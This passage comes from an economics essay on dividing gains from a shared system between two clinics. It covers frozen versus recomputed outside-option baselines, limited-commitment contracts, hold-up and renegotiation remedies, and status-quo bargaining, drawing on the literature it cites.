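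Alternatively, the assistant may have had no effect. People in a crisis may turn to AI because they are already struggling, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply want to defer. The share of moderate or severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but only in data from users who had chosen to send feedback. The kind of people who send feedback may have changed, and the researchers do not blame any particular model. A trial that randomly gave people different versions of an assistant, and later tested how well they managed without one, could separate the effect of training from the effect of who uses the assistant.

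The ratings are also rough. The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a case that one rates mild and the other moderate counts as agreement. More importantly, the study counts losing a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge for themselves or act on their values. In its example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS may be fully in charge of her life, but her outside option if the GPS fails is much worse. A clinic worried about its ability to leave can therefore take little reassurance from the study's low rates.

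### Reputation, competition and law

A provider has some reason to treat Ash well, because treating it badly could put off new customers. But a provider can often pass off deliberate neglect as an ordinary fault. An export tool left broken for three years looks much the same whether the cause is strategy or a small budget. Reputation also becomes a weaker incentive once every clinic in the region has joined, because the provider has no new customers left to win there.

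Competition for new customers protects them best when they foresee that leaving will become harder. As in the two-period price model, providers may then have to give up their later profits through upfront discounts to win customers. A provider would gain nothing overall from making it harder to leave, and if doing so cost money, it would prefer to promise not to. Clinics that don't foresee the problem won't ask for the discount or the promise.

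Contract law can weaken exclusive agreements. *Naked Exclusion, Efficient Breach, and Downstream Competition* (Simpson and Wickelgren, 2007) shows that the argument of Rasmusen and colleagues fails if buyers are final consumers who can break the contract and pay *expectation damages*. These damages leave the seller as well off as if the buyer had kept the contract. In the earlier example, a clinic that left for a cheaper rival would gain 11 and owe the provider 10, so it would leave.

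But they also show that exclusive contracts can keep out rivals when the buyers compete with one another, even if the buyers can break the contract and the rivals don't need many customers. One plausible reason is that competing firms pass much of any saving on to their own customers, so they gain less from a cheaper supplier. Clinics that compete for the same patients may be in this position.

Competition law can also make it harder for the clinics to defend themselves. Jehiel and colleagues mention antitrust penalties as a reason buyers might be unable to pay one another to resist a seller's threats. If Ash and Birch agreed to refuse the provider's terms together, and Birch compensated Ash for holding out, a regulator might see this as two competitors colluding against a supplier.

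## What happens if the baseline is recomputed over time?

Suppose the clinics have agreed to recompute the baseline every January, and Ash's alternative has fallen from 40 to 10 since it joined. Whether Ash's share falls too depends on how the clinics use the new figure, because "recomputing the baseline" could describe either of two rules. Under a *yearly check*, they use it only to confirm that Ash would still rather stay than leave. It would, so Ash keeps its 60, and the terms stay the same until some clinic has a reason to leave. Under *yearly bargaining*, they put the 10 into Nash's formula and divide the 120 again, so Ash's dependence immediately lowers its share to 45.

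### Terms that change only when someone would leave

The theory behind the yearly check comes from research on wages. In *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, Thomas and Worrall (1988) studied a firm and a worker who can each break their agreement without penalty and trade at a fluctuating market wage. The worker dislikes risk and the firm doesn't mind it, so both can gain if the firm pays a steady wage. But in a boom the worker could earn more elsewhere, and in a slump the firm could hire someone cheaper. Economists call this *limited commitment*, because nothing binds the parties to stay.

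An agreement then survives only if each party expects at least as much from staying as from leaving, at every date. This is the *participation constraint*. *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007), an overview of later work, writes the worker's constraint as

V_t ≥ χ(s_t) − C.

V_t is the value the worker expects from date t onwards if she stays. χ(s_t) is the value of her best alternative under current conditions s_t, and C is what it costs her to quit. The firm has a constraint of the same form.

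Each state of the market has a range of wages at which neither side would leave. Last year's wage stays the same if it is still inside that range, and otherwise moves to the nearest end of it.

The rule is simple to apply to the clinics if each expects today's figures to last. Ash's share can be anything from d_A to 120 − d_B. Ash would leave if it got less, and Birch would leave if Ash got more. The table starts from 60/60 and follows the two clinics through five years, with Ash's figure first in each pair.

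| Year | Alternatives | Range for Ash's share | Yearly check | Yearly bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 / 40 | 40 to 80 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 60 |
| 2 | 10 / 40 | 10 to 80 | 60 / 60 | 45 / 75 |
| 3 | 10 / 70 | 10 to 50 | 50 / 70 | 30 / 90 |
| 4 | 10 / 40 | 10 to 80 | 50 / 70 | 45 / 75 |
| 5 | 55 / 40 | 55 to 80 | 55 / 65 | 67.5 / 52.5 |

Ash's alternative collapses in year 2, but the yearly check changes nothing that year. Ash loses money only in year 3, when a hospital chain offers Birch 70 and Ash has to match the offer. The offer is gone by year 4, but Ash doesn't get its 10 back, because Birch is content with 70 and Ash can't credibly threaten to leave. Ash can't recover anything until it has an alternative worth more than 50, which it finds in year 5. So erosion can also hurt Ash under a yearly check, but later and less visibly, by removing Ash's means of reversing a loss.

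If Birch could earn 115 elsewhere while Ash could earn 10, no division of the 120 would keep them both, and they would part.

Thomas and Worrall argue that leaving the wage alone is efficient. Suppose a contract had the wage falling next year even though the firm would not be tempted to leave. The firm could pay slightly less this year and slightly more next year. The worker values steadier income, so she would accept a little less in total, and the firm would keep the difference. The original contract therefore wasn't the best available. This argument holds only if at least one party dislikes risk. If both clinics cared only about their average income, shifting money between years would do no harm, and anyone who preferred the yearly check would have to defend it on other grounds, such as fairness.

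The starting terms depend on each side's bargaining strength or alternatives when the relationship begins. Ash's old baseline of 40 therefore still supports its 60 in year 2, even though the clinics have replaced it with 10 in their records. Once a constraint binds, earlier history no longer affects the terms. For example, if the clinics had started at 70/50, Ash would still have had 50 in year 3.

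### How a planner's weights change

Critch's theorem, described earlier, treats a bargain over a shared machine as a bargain over the weights in its objective. Marcet and Marimon (2009), in *Recursive Contracts*, show what happens to such weights when the parties can leave. One of their examples is a partnership whose members share their risks and invest in a joint project. A planner maximises the weighted sum of the members' utilities, and must satisfy, for each member j and every date t,

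E_t [ u(c_j,t) + β u(c_j,t+1) + β² u(c_j,t+2) + … ] ≥ v_j,t.

Here c is the member's consumption, u is the utility she gets from it, β is a number below 1 that discounts later years, and v_j,t is what she could expect from leaving at date t. Because the left side covers all future years, she may accept a bad year if better ones are likely to follow.

The planner updates member j's weight μ_j by

new μ_j = old μ_j + γ_j,

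where γ_j is the multiplier on her participation constraint. It is zero unless she is on the point of leaving.

If utility is the logarithm of money, the clinics' shares are proportional to their weights. Each clinic starts with a weight of 1 and a share of 60. When Birch gets its offer of 70, the planner has to raise Birch's weight to 1.4, because Birch's share must be 1.4 times the 50 left for Ash. After the offer lapses, Birch's multiplier returns to zero, but its weight stays at 1.4. When Ash can earn 55 in year 5, the planner raises Ash's weight to about 1.18, which gives Ash 55 and Birch 65.

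The increase lasts because the planner can keep Birch more cheaply by spreading the extra money over many years than by paying it all at once. As Marcet and Marimon put it, the planner's only remaining instrument is to upgrade members who are tempted to default. A clinic that depends completely on the system is never tempted to default, so it is never upgraded, however much it contributes or needs.

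### Which rule do employers follow?

The two rules make different predictions about pay. If a firm and a worker bargained afresh whenever conditions changed, the worker's wage should depend on today's labour market. Under limited commitment, it should also depend on the market on the day she was hired and on the best and worst conditions since then, because that is when one side might have forced a change.

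Thomas and Worrall's overview reports that Macis (2006) tested this with records of Italian manufacturing workers and their employers. Current wages depended on the unemployment rate at hiring and on the lowest and highest rates since, but not on conditions before hiring. The influence of the rate at hiring also faded the longer a worker stayed, as expected if later events gradually replace the starting terms.

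Data from other countries fit less well. The highest unemployment rate is the one that would push firms to demand lower wages. Grant (2003) found weaker evidence in American data that it matters, and Devereux and Hart (2007) found in British data that its effect was either insignificant or mostly had the wrong sign. There is stronger support for a model in which workers can leave but firms keep their promises, so that wages rise when workers get better offers and do not fall again. A rival theory, in which contracts protect investments and switching is costly, makes predictions that are hard to distinguish from these. Still, the wage data suggest that many employers don't cut people's pay every time their prospects elsewhere get worse, which is what yearly bargaining would do to Ash.

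### When worse alternatives help both sides

Under limited commitment, a good alternative has a drawback. It makes its owner's promises harder to believe.

Suppose the clinics promise that if one of them floods, the other will contribute 80 towards repairs. Birch floods. By staying, Ash earns 60 a year instead of the 40 it could earn alone, and it looks three years ahead, so staying is worth 60 to it. It would rather leave than pay 80. If both alternatives had been 30, the split would still have been 60/60, but staying would have been worth 90, and Ash would have paid. Both clinics are safer from floods because both have more to lose by leaving. (This ignores interest, and any help that Ash might need itself one day.)

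Thomas and Worrall assume a harsh penalty for the same reason. In their model, nobody will ever again sign a long-term contract with a party that has broken one. In Marcet and Marimon's partnership, if the penalty for leaving is severe enough, no constraint binds and the weights keep their starting values. Kocherlakota, in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing Without Commitment*, considers two people who share risks but can't bind themselves to future payments. If at least one ideal way of sharing can be sustained without binding promises, any efficient arrangement they start with eventually settles into an ideal one.

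This argument gives a provider only a limited defence of lock-in. If the clinics could already keep their promises with alternatives of 40, they gain nothing when the alternatives fall to 30. The benefit is also unequal when only one clinic becomes dependent. If Ash's alternative is 10 and Birch's is 40, staying is worth 150 to Ash over three years but only 60 to Birch, so Ash will pay for Birch's flood even though Birch won't pay for Ash's.

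Clinics can also make promises credible without losing their ability to code claims. The overview describes work by Gauthier and colleagues (1997) in which a party that may be tempted to leave pays something in advance. Ash and Birch could each deposit 20 at the start of the year and forfeit it if they leave. Whoever holds the deposits may be tempted to keep them, so a neutral third party should hold them.

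### Bargaining afresh every year

If Ash and Birch bargain every year, each decline in Ash's alternative lowers Ash's share. When the alternative falls from 40 to 30, 20 and then 10, while Birch's stays at 40, Ash's share falls from 60 to 55, 50 and then 45.

Marcusse (2017), in *Bargaining in an Ongoing Exchange with Renegotiation*, gives conditions under which two parties would behave like this without anyone imposing a formula. In the model, a firm and a worker produce together continuously, can't commit to future wages, and can reopen talks at any time. If counteroffers come quickly enough, each state of the world has one equilibrium wage. Neither side reopens talks until the state changes, when the wage moves to a new Nash split.

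The model also shows which alternative counts. Let x be Ash's share, let z_A and z_B be what the clinics earn while they are still arguing, and let G_A and G_B be what each gains in the long run by staying together instead of parting. If b is the risk per year that an argument ends the relationship, and the clinics don't mind risk, Marcusse's condition becomes

x − z_A + b G_A = (120 − x) − z_B + b G_B.

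If disputes never end the relationship, b is zero and what Ash could earn by leaving doesn't affect the split. If the system also keeps serving both clinics equally during a dispute, z_A equals z_B and each gets 60, even though Ash's alternative has fallen to 10. Ash ends up with 45 only if its weaker position reduces what it earns during a dispute or after a breakdown. A contract that keeps the system running during negotiations would therefore protect Ash from part of the decline. A shared system that automatically puts the current outside options into Nash's formula would remove that protection, because it would calculate the split every January as if the relationship were about to end.

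### Paying to stay able to leave

A clinic that expects yearly bargaining has a reason to spend money on an alternative it never intends to use. Suppose Ash could keep its alternative at 40 by paying 8 a year for an old software licence and a clerk who practises billing by hand. It would then be left with 60 − 8 = 52 instead of 45, but the two clinics' combined total would fall from 120 to 112.

If Birch's alternative will also fall to 10 without upkeep, both clinics face the same choice. In each cell, Ash's result comes first.

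| | Birch pays for upkeep | Birch doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash pays for upkeep** | 52 / 52 | 67 / 45 |
| **Ash doesn't** | 45 / 67 | 60 / 60 |

Ash and Birch each earn 7 more by paying, whatever the other does. So both pay, and they divide the benefits as they would have if neither had paid, but together they lose 16 a year.

Some of this spending is useful as insurance. If the system has a 5% chance of failing for a year, upkeep saves each clinic an expected 1.5 a year (5% of the 30 it would otherwise lose). The other 6.5 of the spending buys only bargaining power.

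When only Ash's alternative is at risk, Birch could pay Ash to stop. Ash would accept anything over 7 a year, and Birch would offer anything up to 15. But once Ash has let its clerk go and its alternative has fallen to 10, Birch has no reason to keep paying. Ash should expect this, so it would want the money in advance or a promise a court would enforce.

The same problem can stop the clinics from making the system better. Suppose an upgrade would raise their joint earnings by g a year but lower Ash's alternative by ℓ, because it replaces some of Ash's old procedures. Under yearly bargaining, Ash's share changes by

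(g − ℓ)/2.

If an upgrade worth 10 reduced the value of Ash's alternative by 30, Ash's share would fall by 10. Ash would therefore refuse the upgrade, and the clinics would miss out on the extra 10. Under a yearly check, Ash could keep its 60, take half of the gain and agree to the upgrade.

Couples can face this choice when one partner gets a better job in another city. Moving may raise their joint income but leave the other partner with poorer prospects, and therefore less say in later decisions. Marimon and Rendahl (2009), in *Recursive Bargaining with Endogenous Threats*, discuss a model of marriage by Lundberg and Pollak (2003) in which spouses weigh what they have together now against their future bargaining power. Inefficient choices are likely in that model, which covers a single decision and takes as given how outside investments change each spouse's share.

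Marimon and Rendahl study a partnership over time in a draft marked preliminary. Each year one partner decides how much effort to put into the partnership and how much into attracting outside offers. The other partner has no usable alternative, much like a fully dependent Ash. As in the yearly check, the terms change only when an outside offer beats what the first partner already gets.

So the yearly check still allows some waste. It removes Ash's reason to maintain an alternative worth less than its share, but Birch can still profit from finding one worth more. If Birch spends 15 courting the hospital chain and receives an offer of 70, its yearly share rises by 10 and stays at that level after the offer lapses. Birch recovers the 15 in a year and a half, but the clinics have produced nothing extra.

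In the draft's model, under some simplifying assumptions, this stops after a finite time because outside offers have an upper limit. Once the partner's share is large enough, no offer can improve on it. If nobody would ever pay Birch more than 80, Birch stops looking when it gets 80. From then on the clinics waste nothing, and Ash has 40.

### When today's agreement is tomorrow's default

The clinics could also ignore outside options during negotiations and agree that last year's terms continue if they can't settle on new ones. Ash's lost skills would then not matter as long as Birch preferred the old terms to leaving. Flamini (2023), in *The Role of the Status-Quo in Dynamic Bargaining*, finds that partners in this position keep the existing division if it is Pareto efficient, and otherwise move to one that is.

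When the baseline is recomputed over time, every concession becomes permanent unless both sides agree to undo it. Dziuda and Loeper's *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* shows that this can make people with very similar preferences behave as though they were strongly opposed. If they are very patient, negotiations can stop altogether.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Each year the clinics choose between separate and pooled appointments, and they can't pay each other. Half of all years have a bad flu season, when Ash gains 2 from pooling and Birch gains 6. In ordinary years, Ash loses 4 from pooling and Birch gains 1. The clinics start with separate appointments in a flu year, so both would gain from pooling that year. But if Ash agrees, pooling becomes the default and Birch will block any return to separate appointments. Ash would then lose an average of 1 a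 year, so it refuses.

| What the default is next year | What the clinics do | Ash's average gain | Birch's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever they chose this year | Never pool | 0 | 0 |
| Separate appointments, whatever they chose | Pool in flu years only | 1 | 3 |

The second row is a *sunset provision*, which makes each agreement expire automatically. Dziuda and Loeper find that it improves welfare under mild conditions. Requiring fewer people to consent to a change helps too, though with two clinics that would mean letting one overrule the other.

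Payments between the parties can also end the deadlock. Flamini's partners decide how to divide a profit and how much of it to reinvest. If their shares carry over from year to year but they must agree on investment each time, the more patient partner can give up some income now to persuade the other to invest. This works only if their levels of patience are not too different. A partner who cares very little about the future can always refuse and keep investment at zero. In the flu example, Birch could offer Ash more than 1 a year in return for permanent pooling. Both would gain, but their combined payoff would still be lower than with the sunset provision.

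Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, finds that lasting precedents can make people bargain less hard, even though they make every win worth more. In each period, two players can either stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a demand that they cannot take back. If their demands add up to more than there is to share, they get nothing that period. If both stay flexible, they use the status quo.

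When past agreements do not affect the status quo, anyone who commits to a demand in the equilibria that Pei studies demands everything. Suppose two clinics are dividing 120 and the status quo is 60 each. A clinic gains nothing by paying to demand 60 or less, so it only makes demands above 60. Any such demand, whatever its size, succeeds if the other clinic is flexible and clashes if the other clinic also demands more than 60. A clinic that demands more than 60 might therefore as well demand all 120.

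When each division sets the next status quo, staying flexible becomes dangerous, because the other clinic could take everything and make that the precedent. Each clinic then has a reason to insist on half, even at a small loss to itself. Pei shows that if players are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both demand half in almost every period. There are also worse equilibria, and the theory does not establish that the clinics would reach the good one. A precedent is also very valuable to whoever wins it, so if Ash gave in once, it could be worse off for many years.

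These results conflict on whether last year's terms should carry over. Dziuda and Loeper study changing circumstances, where a default that resets itself makes it safer to experiment. In Pei's model, the main danger is an ultimatum, and a lasting precedent gives people a reason to resist one. The flu example is more relevant to two clinics that mostly argue about how to adapt to new conditions.

### Priorities that shift because of predictions

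A system's weights can also change for reasons unrelated to anyone's outside option. Critch and Russell show that when principals hold different beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy gives more weight over time to those whose beliefs better predicted what the system observes. Starting from w_j, principal j's weight becomes proportional to

w_j × P_j(observations),

where P_j is the probability that principal j gave to those observations in advance, given what the system did. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights keep their original proportions.

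The cake policy from the first section is an example, since the person who was right about the colour gets the cake. Critch and Russell prove that a system with fixed weights cannot carry out that policy if it judges each action by what the principals expect after seeing the cake. Any policy such a system follows is worse than the cake policy for at least one of them, judged by their expectations before seeing the cake.

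For contrast with the yearly check, suppose the clinics start with equal weights and disagree about whether Ash's clerks will still be able to code claims by hand in five years. Ash thinks the chance that they will have lost the skill is 10%, and Birch thinks it is 50%. If utility is again the logarithm of money, the Pareto optimal policy gives Ash about 77 of the 120 if the skill survives and 20 if it doesn't. Each clinic prefers this to a guaranteed 60 because each trusts its own forecast.

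If the skill disappears, Ash's share falls to 20 because Ash made a bad prediction, and it would have fallen just as far if the bet had been about the weather. But a bet about skills loses Ash money just when its alternative is also getting worse. If Ash could still earn 40 alone, it would leave rather than accept 20, and a yearly check would limit the loss by giving it 40. Because Ash can now earn only 10 alone, it stays and bears the full loss.

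## What happens if the baseline is frozen at entry?

Ash and Birch could instead record a baseline of 40 each on the day they join and never change it. Ash's outside option might still fall to 10, but the system would have to give Ash at least 40. If the clinics also keep using the recorded baselines in Nash's formula, Ash's share stays at 60. If they use them only to set the minimum, Ash's share could fall to 40.

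The main advantage of freezing the baseline is that nobody can lower Ash's by damaging its real alternative. Under yearly bargaining, Birch came out 1 ahead when it overpaid by 5 to hire away Ash's last billing clerk. With frozen baselines, it would lose the 5. A system that counts Birch's earnings double would also gain nothing from Ash's dependence.

A frozen baseline also lets Ash commit itself to the system without reducing its later share. Under yearly bargaining, Ash refused an upgrade worth 10 a year because the upgrade would have cut its alternative by 30 and its share by 10. With a frozen baseline, the same upgrade raises Ash's share by 5, so Ash agrees.

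Ash's real alternative still matters for anything the guarantee leaves out, such as how quickly the provider answers support calls.

### Contracts that set the default

A frozen baseline works much like a contract that states what happens if later talks fail. Several economists have proposed such contracts as a solution to hold-up. In *Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994), the parties can always renegotiate, but their contract sets the default that applies if talks break down and gives one side all the bargaining power. The paper shows that a contract can assign this power through a penalty for delay, or through a deposit that is returned without interest, because the deposit's owner loses more interest each day the talks go on. Tai-Yeong Chung made a related argument in 1991.

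*Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) shows what an ordinary fixed-price contract can achieve. In the model, two sides first agree on a quantity, a price per unit and an up-front payment. One of them then invests, without knowing how useful the investment will be. Once both have learned the costs and benefits, they can renegotiate the quantity. If they can't agree, a court will enforce the original contract, a remedy called *specific performance*.

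The investor in the paper is a seller who lowers its own production costs, but the reasoning also works for a buyer such as Ash. In the earlier hold-up example, Ash invested only 25 when the best amount was 100. To get the same numbers, suppose the system handles Ash's claims in batches, and each batch is worth 2√x more to Ash if it spends x on adapting its routines. The best number of batches for the system to handle is 15 in the half of all years when computing is cheap, and 5 in the other half, when it is expensive. The average is 10, so the investment's average net gain is 20√x − x, as in the earlier example.

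Suppose Ash now has a contract for 10 batches at a fixed price, and the two sides split any gain from renegotiating evenly. In a cheap year, Ash keeps the whole benefit of its investment on the 10 contracted batches, or 20√x. It has no right to the 5 extra batches, so it has to bargain for them and keeps only half the benefit, 5√x. In total, Ash gets 25√x of the 30√x its investment produces. Edlin and Reichelstein call the missing 5√x a *holdup tax*.

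In an expensive year, the provider wants to handle only 5 batches. Ash could insist on 10, so the provider has to compensate it for giving up the other 5. The compensation is what those batches would have been worth to Ash, plus half of what the two sides save by dropping them. A larger investment makes the batches more valuable and the saving smaller. Ash ends up with 20√x − 5√x = 15√x. Its investment has produced only 10√x, and the extra 5√x is a *breach subsidy*.

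Ash's return averages 20√x over the two kinds of year, which is what its investment produces, so Ash invests 100. With k batches in the contract, the average is (10 + k)√x, which gives the following results.

| Batches in the contract | Ash invests | Total net gain from the investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 5 | 56.25 | 93.75 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 225 | 75 |

A contract that promises far too much work is as wasteful as no contract, because Ash then invests for batches that the system will rarely handle. The right default is the average amount of work worth doing.

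The contract for 10 batches works even if one side gets more than half of the gains from renegotiation, as long as the split stays constant. This is useful because nobody can predict who will be the stronger negotiator in ten years. The same reasoning explains the solution of Chung and of Aghion and colleagues. If the provider gets all the gains from renegotiation, Ash still earns 20√x on its contracted batches and invests 100. The provider keeps the full return on anything it spends to cut its own costs, so it also invests the right amount.

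The outcome changes if the court awards expectation damages for breach instead. The provider can then cancel the unwanted batches without Ash's consent by paying for Ash's whole loss. Ash gets 20√x in expensive years, and under a contract for 10 batches it invests about 127. The best contract would promise only about 8.3 batches. Edlin and Reichelstein find that this remedy works badly when both sides invest, because the side that breaks the contract gets no breach subsidy.

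A simpler contract can sometimes be enough. In *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) describe a contract that lets the seller decide whether to deliver and sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. If courts can verify delivery, this contract produces efficient investment without special rules for renegotiation.

A frozen baseline of 40 encourages less investment than any of these contracts, because a fixed sum of money doesn't grow when Ash invests. In the hold-up example where each unit Ash invested cut its alternative by half a unit, Ash stopped investing at 16. Freezing the baseline removes that penalty, so Ash invests 25. To reach 100, Ash needs a right to a level of service, so that its fallback improves as it invests.

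### When the investment helps someone else

Some of Ash's work may benefit mainly the provider. Its clerks might spend hours correcting the system's mistakes, so that each batch costs the provider 2√x less to process, while Ash gains nothing directly. *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (Che and Hausch, 1999) calls such work *cooperative investment* and reaches a very different result.

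With a contract for 10 batches, the provider gets the lower cost on those 10 whether or not talks succeed, so Ash can't charge for it. In a cheap year, Ash gets half the benefit on the 5 extra batches, or 5√x. In an expensive year, the 5 unwanted batches are less of a burden to the provider, so it pays Ash less to give them up, and Ash loses 5√x. The average return is zero, so Ash invests nothing. It invests 6.25 if the contract covers 5 batches and 25 if there is no contract.

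The parties therefore do best without a contract. Hausch and Che prove this for cooperative investments in general, if the parties can't commit not to renegotiate. Many investments help both sides, and Goeller and Stremitzer study these hybrid cases. In the example here, a contract encourages Ash to invest only if Ash gets more than half of the benefit.

A baseline set in money doesn't have this drawback, because neither side's fallback changes when Ash corrects a mistake. Ash would invest 25, as it would without a contract. A right to service is therefore better for work that helps Ash, and a fixed sum is safer for work that helps the others.

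Later papers question how general the negative result is. Evans (2005), in *Simple Efficient Contracts in Complex Environments*, studies a contract that lets one side set the terms after both have invested and gives the other an option to accept that never expires. Because production can wait while the parties talk, renegotiation can end in more than one way. The parties can then expect a good outcome if both invested properly and a bad one for whoever didn't, which makes efficient investment possible but not certain. Vercammen, in *Cooperative Investment and the Value of Contracting with Transaction Costs*, finds that contracts are generally valuable in the same setting under a different assumption about what buyer and seller know. Che and Chung (1999), in *Contract Damages and Cooperative Investments*, find that the legal remedy also matters. Expectation damages induce no cooperative investment,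 but damages that refund what the injured party spent can lead to the efficient amount.

*To trade, or not to trade, that is the question* (Che and Sákovics, 2019) gives a reason to be wary of generous fallbacks. In its example, two parties can create 2 together, or 5 if one of them first invests at a cost of c. The investor can invest at any time until the talks end. If a single refusal ends the talks, the investor is willing to invest at a cost of up to 1.5, whether the contract gives each party 1 or ½ after a breakdown. If talks will very probably continue after a refusal, the limit stays at 1.5 with a fallback of 1 each but rises to 2 with a fallback of ½ each. A generous fallback makes it more attractive to avoid the cost by waiting for the talks to collapse. A third contract, which pays ½ each after investment and nothing without it, raises the limit to 2.5. This suggests that Ash's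 floor should depend on Ash doing its part, if anyone can check that it has.

People may also respond to contracts in ways these models leave out. *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports an experiment with 960 participants in which investments benefited the other party. Option contracts clearly increased investment, although standard theory predicts they would be useless when the parties can renegotiate. This may be because people treat a contract as a reference point and judge later offers against it. If so, a written baseline of 40 could protect Ash because Birch's owner thinks of 40 as Ash's due. That effect would probably be weaker if software calculates the split.

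### Separate decisions about this year and next year

A frozen baseline also keeps this year's concessions from becoming next year's default. *Explicit and implicit status-quo determination in dynamic bargaining* (Zápal, 2012) compares two rules for a committee that meets repeatedly. Under the implicit rule, whatever the committee chooses becomes the default for the next meeting. Under the explicit rule, the committee chooses today's policy and the next default separately.

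In the model, a chair makes every proposal and a second member has to approve it. Chance determines whether they want the same policy in a given period. Under the implicit rule, they fail to adopt a policy even when they both want it, because it would affect their later bargaining positions, and they soon reach gridlock. Under the explicit rule, they adopt the shared policy whenever they agree, and their decisions keep responding to events. But the chair becomes more powerful and can push through policies that the other member finds too extreme. Neither rule is always better for the committee as a whole.

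Zápal's example of the explicit rule is the European Union's 3% limit on budget deficits. The European Commission can tolerate a larger deficit during a long slump without changing the limit for later years. Similarly, Ash could accept 35 in a bad year and keep its baseline of 40. The danger is that a provider who drafts every proposal could offer Ash an extra 5 this year in return for a baseline of 30 from then on. A clinic short of cash might accept, although the lower baseline would cost it 5 a year under Nash's formula.

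### When the system can't pay

Suppose insurers reject an unusual number of claims one year and the clinics earn only 70 together. Their floors add up to 80, so the system can't pay both in full. An equal cut would give each clinic 35, but Birch could still earn 40 alone and would leave. Ash could earn only 10 alone and has to stay. To keep Birch, the system has to pay it 40, which leaves Ash with 30. In a bad year, the loss falls on the clinic with the worse real alternative, even though both have the same frozen baseline.

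A reserve fund could prevent this. If the clinics set aside 2 a year between them, they could cover the shortfall of 10 after five good years. The provider could also promise to make up any shortfall, but that guarantee depends on the provider's finances, and a fault serious enough to hurt every member at once would probably hurt the provider too.

### When the old figure no longer fits

If Ash could earn 65 elsewhere, a floor of 40 adds no protection. Using the frozen figures in Nash's formula would also do harm, because Ash would get 60 and leave, even though the clinics earn 120 together and would earn only 105 apart.

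A frozen baseline is worse for Ash if independent clinics now earn 65 but Ash has lost the skills to work independently. The system can then keep its promise by paying Ash 40, which is 25 less than Ash would probably have earned had it never joined. Inflation has a similar effect. If prices rise 3% a year, then after ten years 40 buys only what about 30 bought at the start.

### Less reason to stay prepared

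People who have insurance may take fewer precautions, which economists call *moral hazard*. Under yearly bargaining, Ash paid 8 a year to keep its alternative at 40. With frozen figures, Ash would stop paying for this upkeep. Stopping mostly saves money, because the upkeep was worth only 1.5 a year as protection against a system failure, and Ash would still take cheaper precautions for its own sake. But if the guarantee also promises 40 during a failure or after Ash leaves, Ash has no reason to take even those precautions. It wouldn't spend 1 a year to back up its records, even though the backup saves 1.5, because someone else would get the benefit. If Birch reasons the same way, neither clinic will be able to work on the day the system fails.

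Insurers often deal with this by making the customer bear part of the loss. The clinics could give the frozen figure a weight of 80% and the current one 20%. With Ash's current alternative at 10, its baseline would be 34 and its share 57. The weighting would also bring back a fifth of Birch's reward for damaging Ash's alternative. Hiring Ash's clerk would earn Birch 1.2 a year, still much less than the 5 it would cost.

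### More at stake on the day of entry

Freezing the baseline makes one day's figure matter for years. Suppose someone lowers Ash's alternative by 10 for a single year. Under yearly bargaining, this costs Ash 5. If it happens in the year Ash joins and the formula uses frozen figures, it costs Ash 5 every year, or 50 over a decade. The provider therefore has more reason to weaken Ash before Ash signs. It might offer a long free trial, during which Ash lets its bookkeeper go, or persuade insurers to stop accepting paper claims. Ash also has more reason to exaggerate what it could earn alone. The clinics could make both tactics harder by using Ash's average earnings over the three years before the provider came to the region as the baseline.

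Clinics that join late start from lower baselines. In the example with forty-one clinics, each one that joins cuts what the others could earn outside by half a unit, so the first gets a baseline of 40, the thirty-first gets 25 and the last gets 20. These baselines add up to 1,230. Once all the clinics have joined, they earn a total of 1,312, which is enough to cover every baseline but less than the 1,640 they earned before the system existed. If every clinic had a baseline of 40 from the day the system launched, the system couldn't pay them all, and the members would find out that it had made them poorer.

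### A guarantee the provider can withdraw

If the provider can cancel the guarantee with 90 days' notice, Ash's protection lasts 90 days. After that, Ash has to bargain with an alternative worth 10 to fall back on. A three-year contract that uses current figures at each renewal also protects Ash only until the next renewal, when the baseline is recomputed.

A guarantee can fail even if nobody cancels it. Edlin and Reichelstein point out that a contract has no effect on renegotiation if neither side would go to court to enforce it. If the provider pays Ash 15 too little one year and a lawsuit would cost 20, Ash may well not sue. The guarantee would be easier to enforce if an independent third party held a deposit from the provider and could pay Ash out of it.

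### Combining old and new figures

Several rules fall between freezing the baseline and recomputing it every year. The table shows Ash's baseline under each rule in three situations. In the first, Ash's skills fade and its alternative falls to 10, while similar independent clinics still earn 40. In the second, the region booms, and both Ash's alternative and independent clinics' earnings rise to 65. In the third, Ash's alternative falls to 10 during a slump that cuts independent clinics' earnings to 30.

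| Rule | Skills fade | Boom | Skills fade in a slump | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 40 | 40 | 40 | Ash's alternative at entry |
| Recomputed | 10 | 65 | 10 | Ash's alternative every year |
| Higher of the two | 40 | 65 | 40 | The entry figure and any better offer |
| Indexed | 40 | 65 | 30 | The entry figure and the earnings of similar clinics outside |
| Adjusted for outside causes | 40 | 65 | 30 | Why Ash's alternative changed |
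| Frozen for five years, then recomputed | 40, then 10 | 40, then 65 | 40, then 10 | Ash's alternative every five years |

Taking the higher of the two figures is the most generous rule for Ash. It is also fairly easy to apply, because the current figure matters only when Ash claims it could do better elsewhere, which it can prove with a written offer. But the system is more likely to run out of money. Suppose Ash could earn 85 elsewhere, while Birch has become dependent and could earn only 10. Birch's floor is still 40, so the floors add up to 125. The system can't pay that from 120, even though the clinics would earn only 95 apart. The rule also gives each clinic a reason to seek outside offers, and others a reason to damage any alternative worth more than 40.

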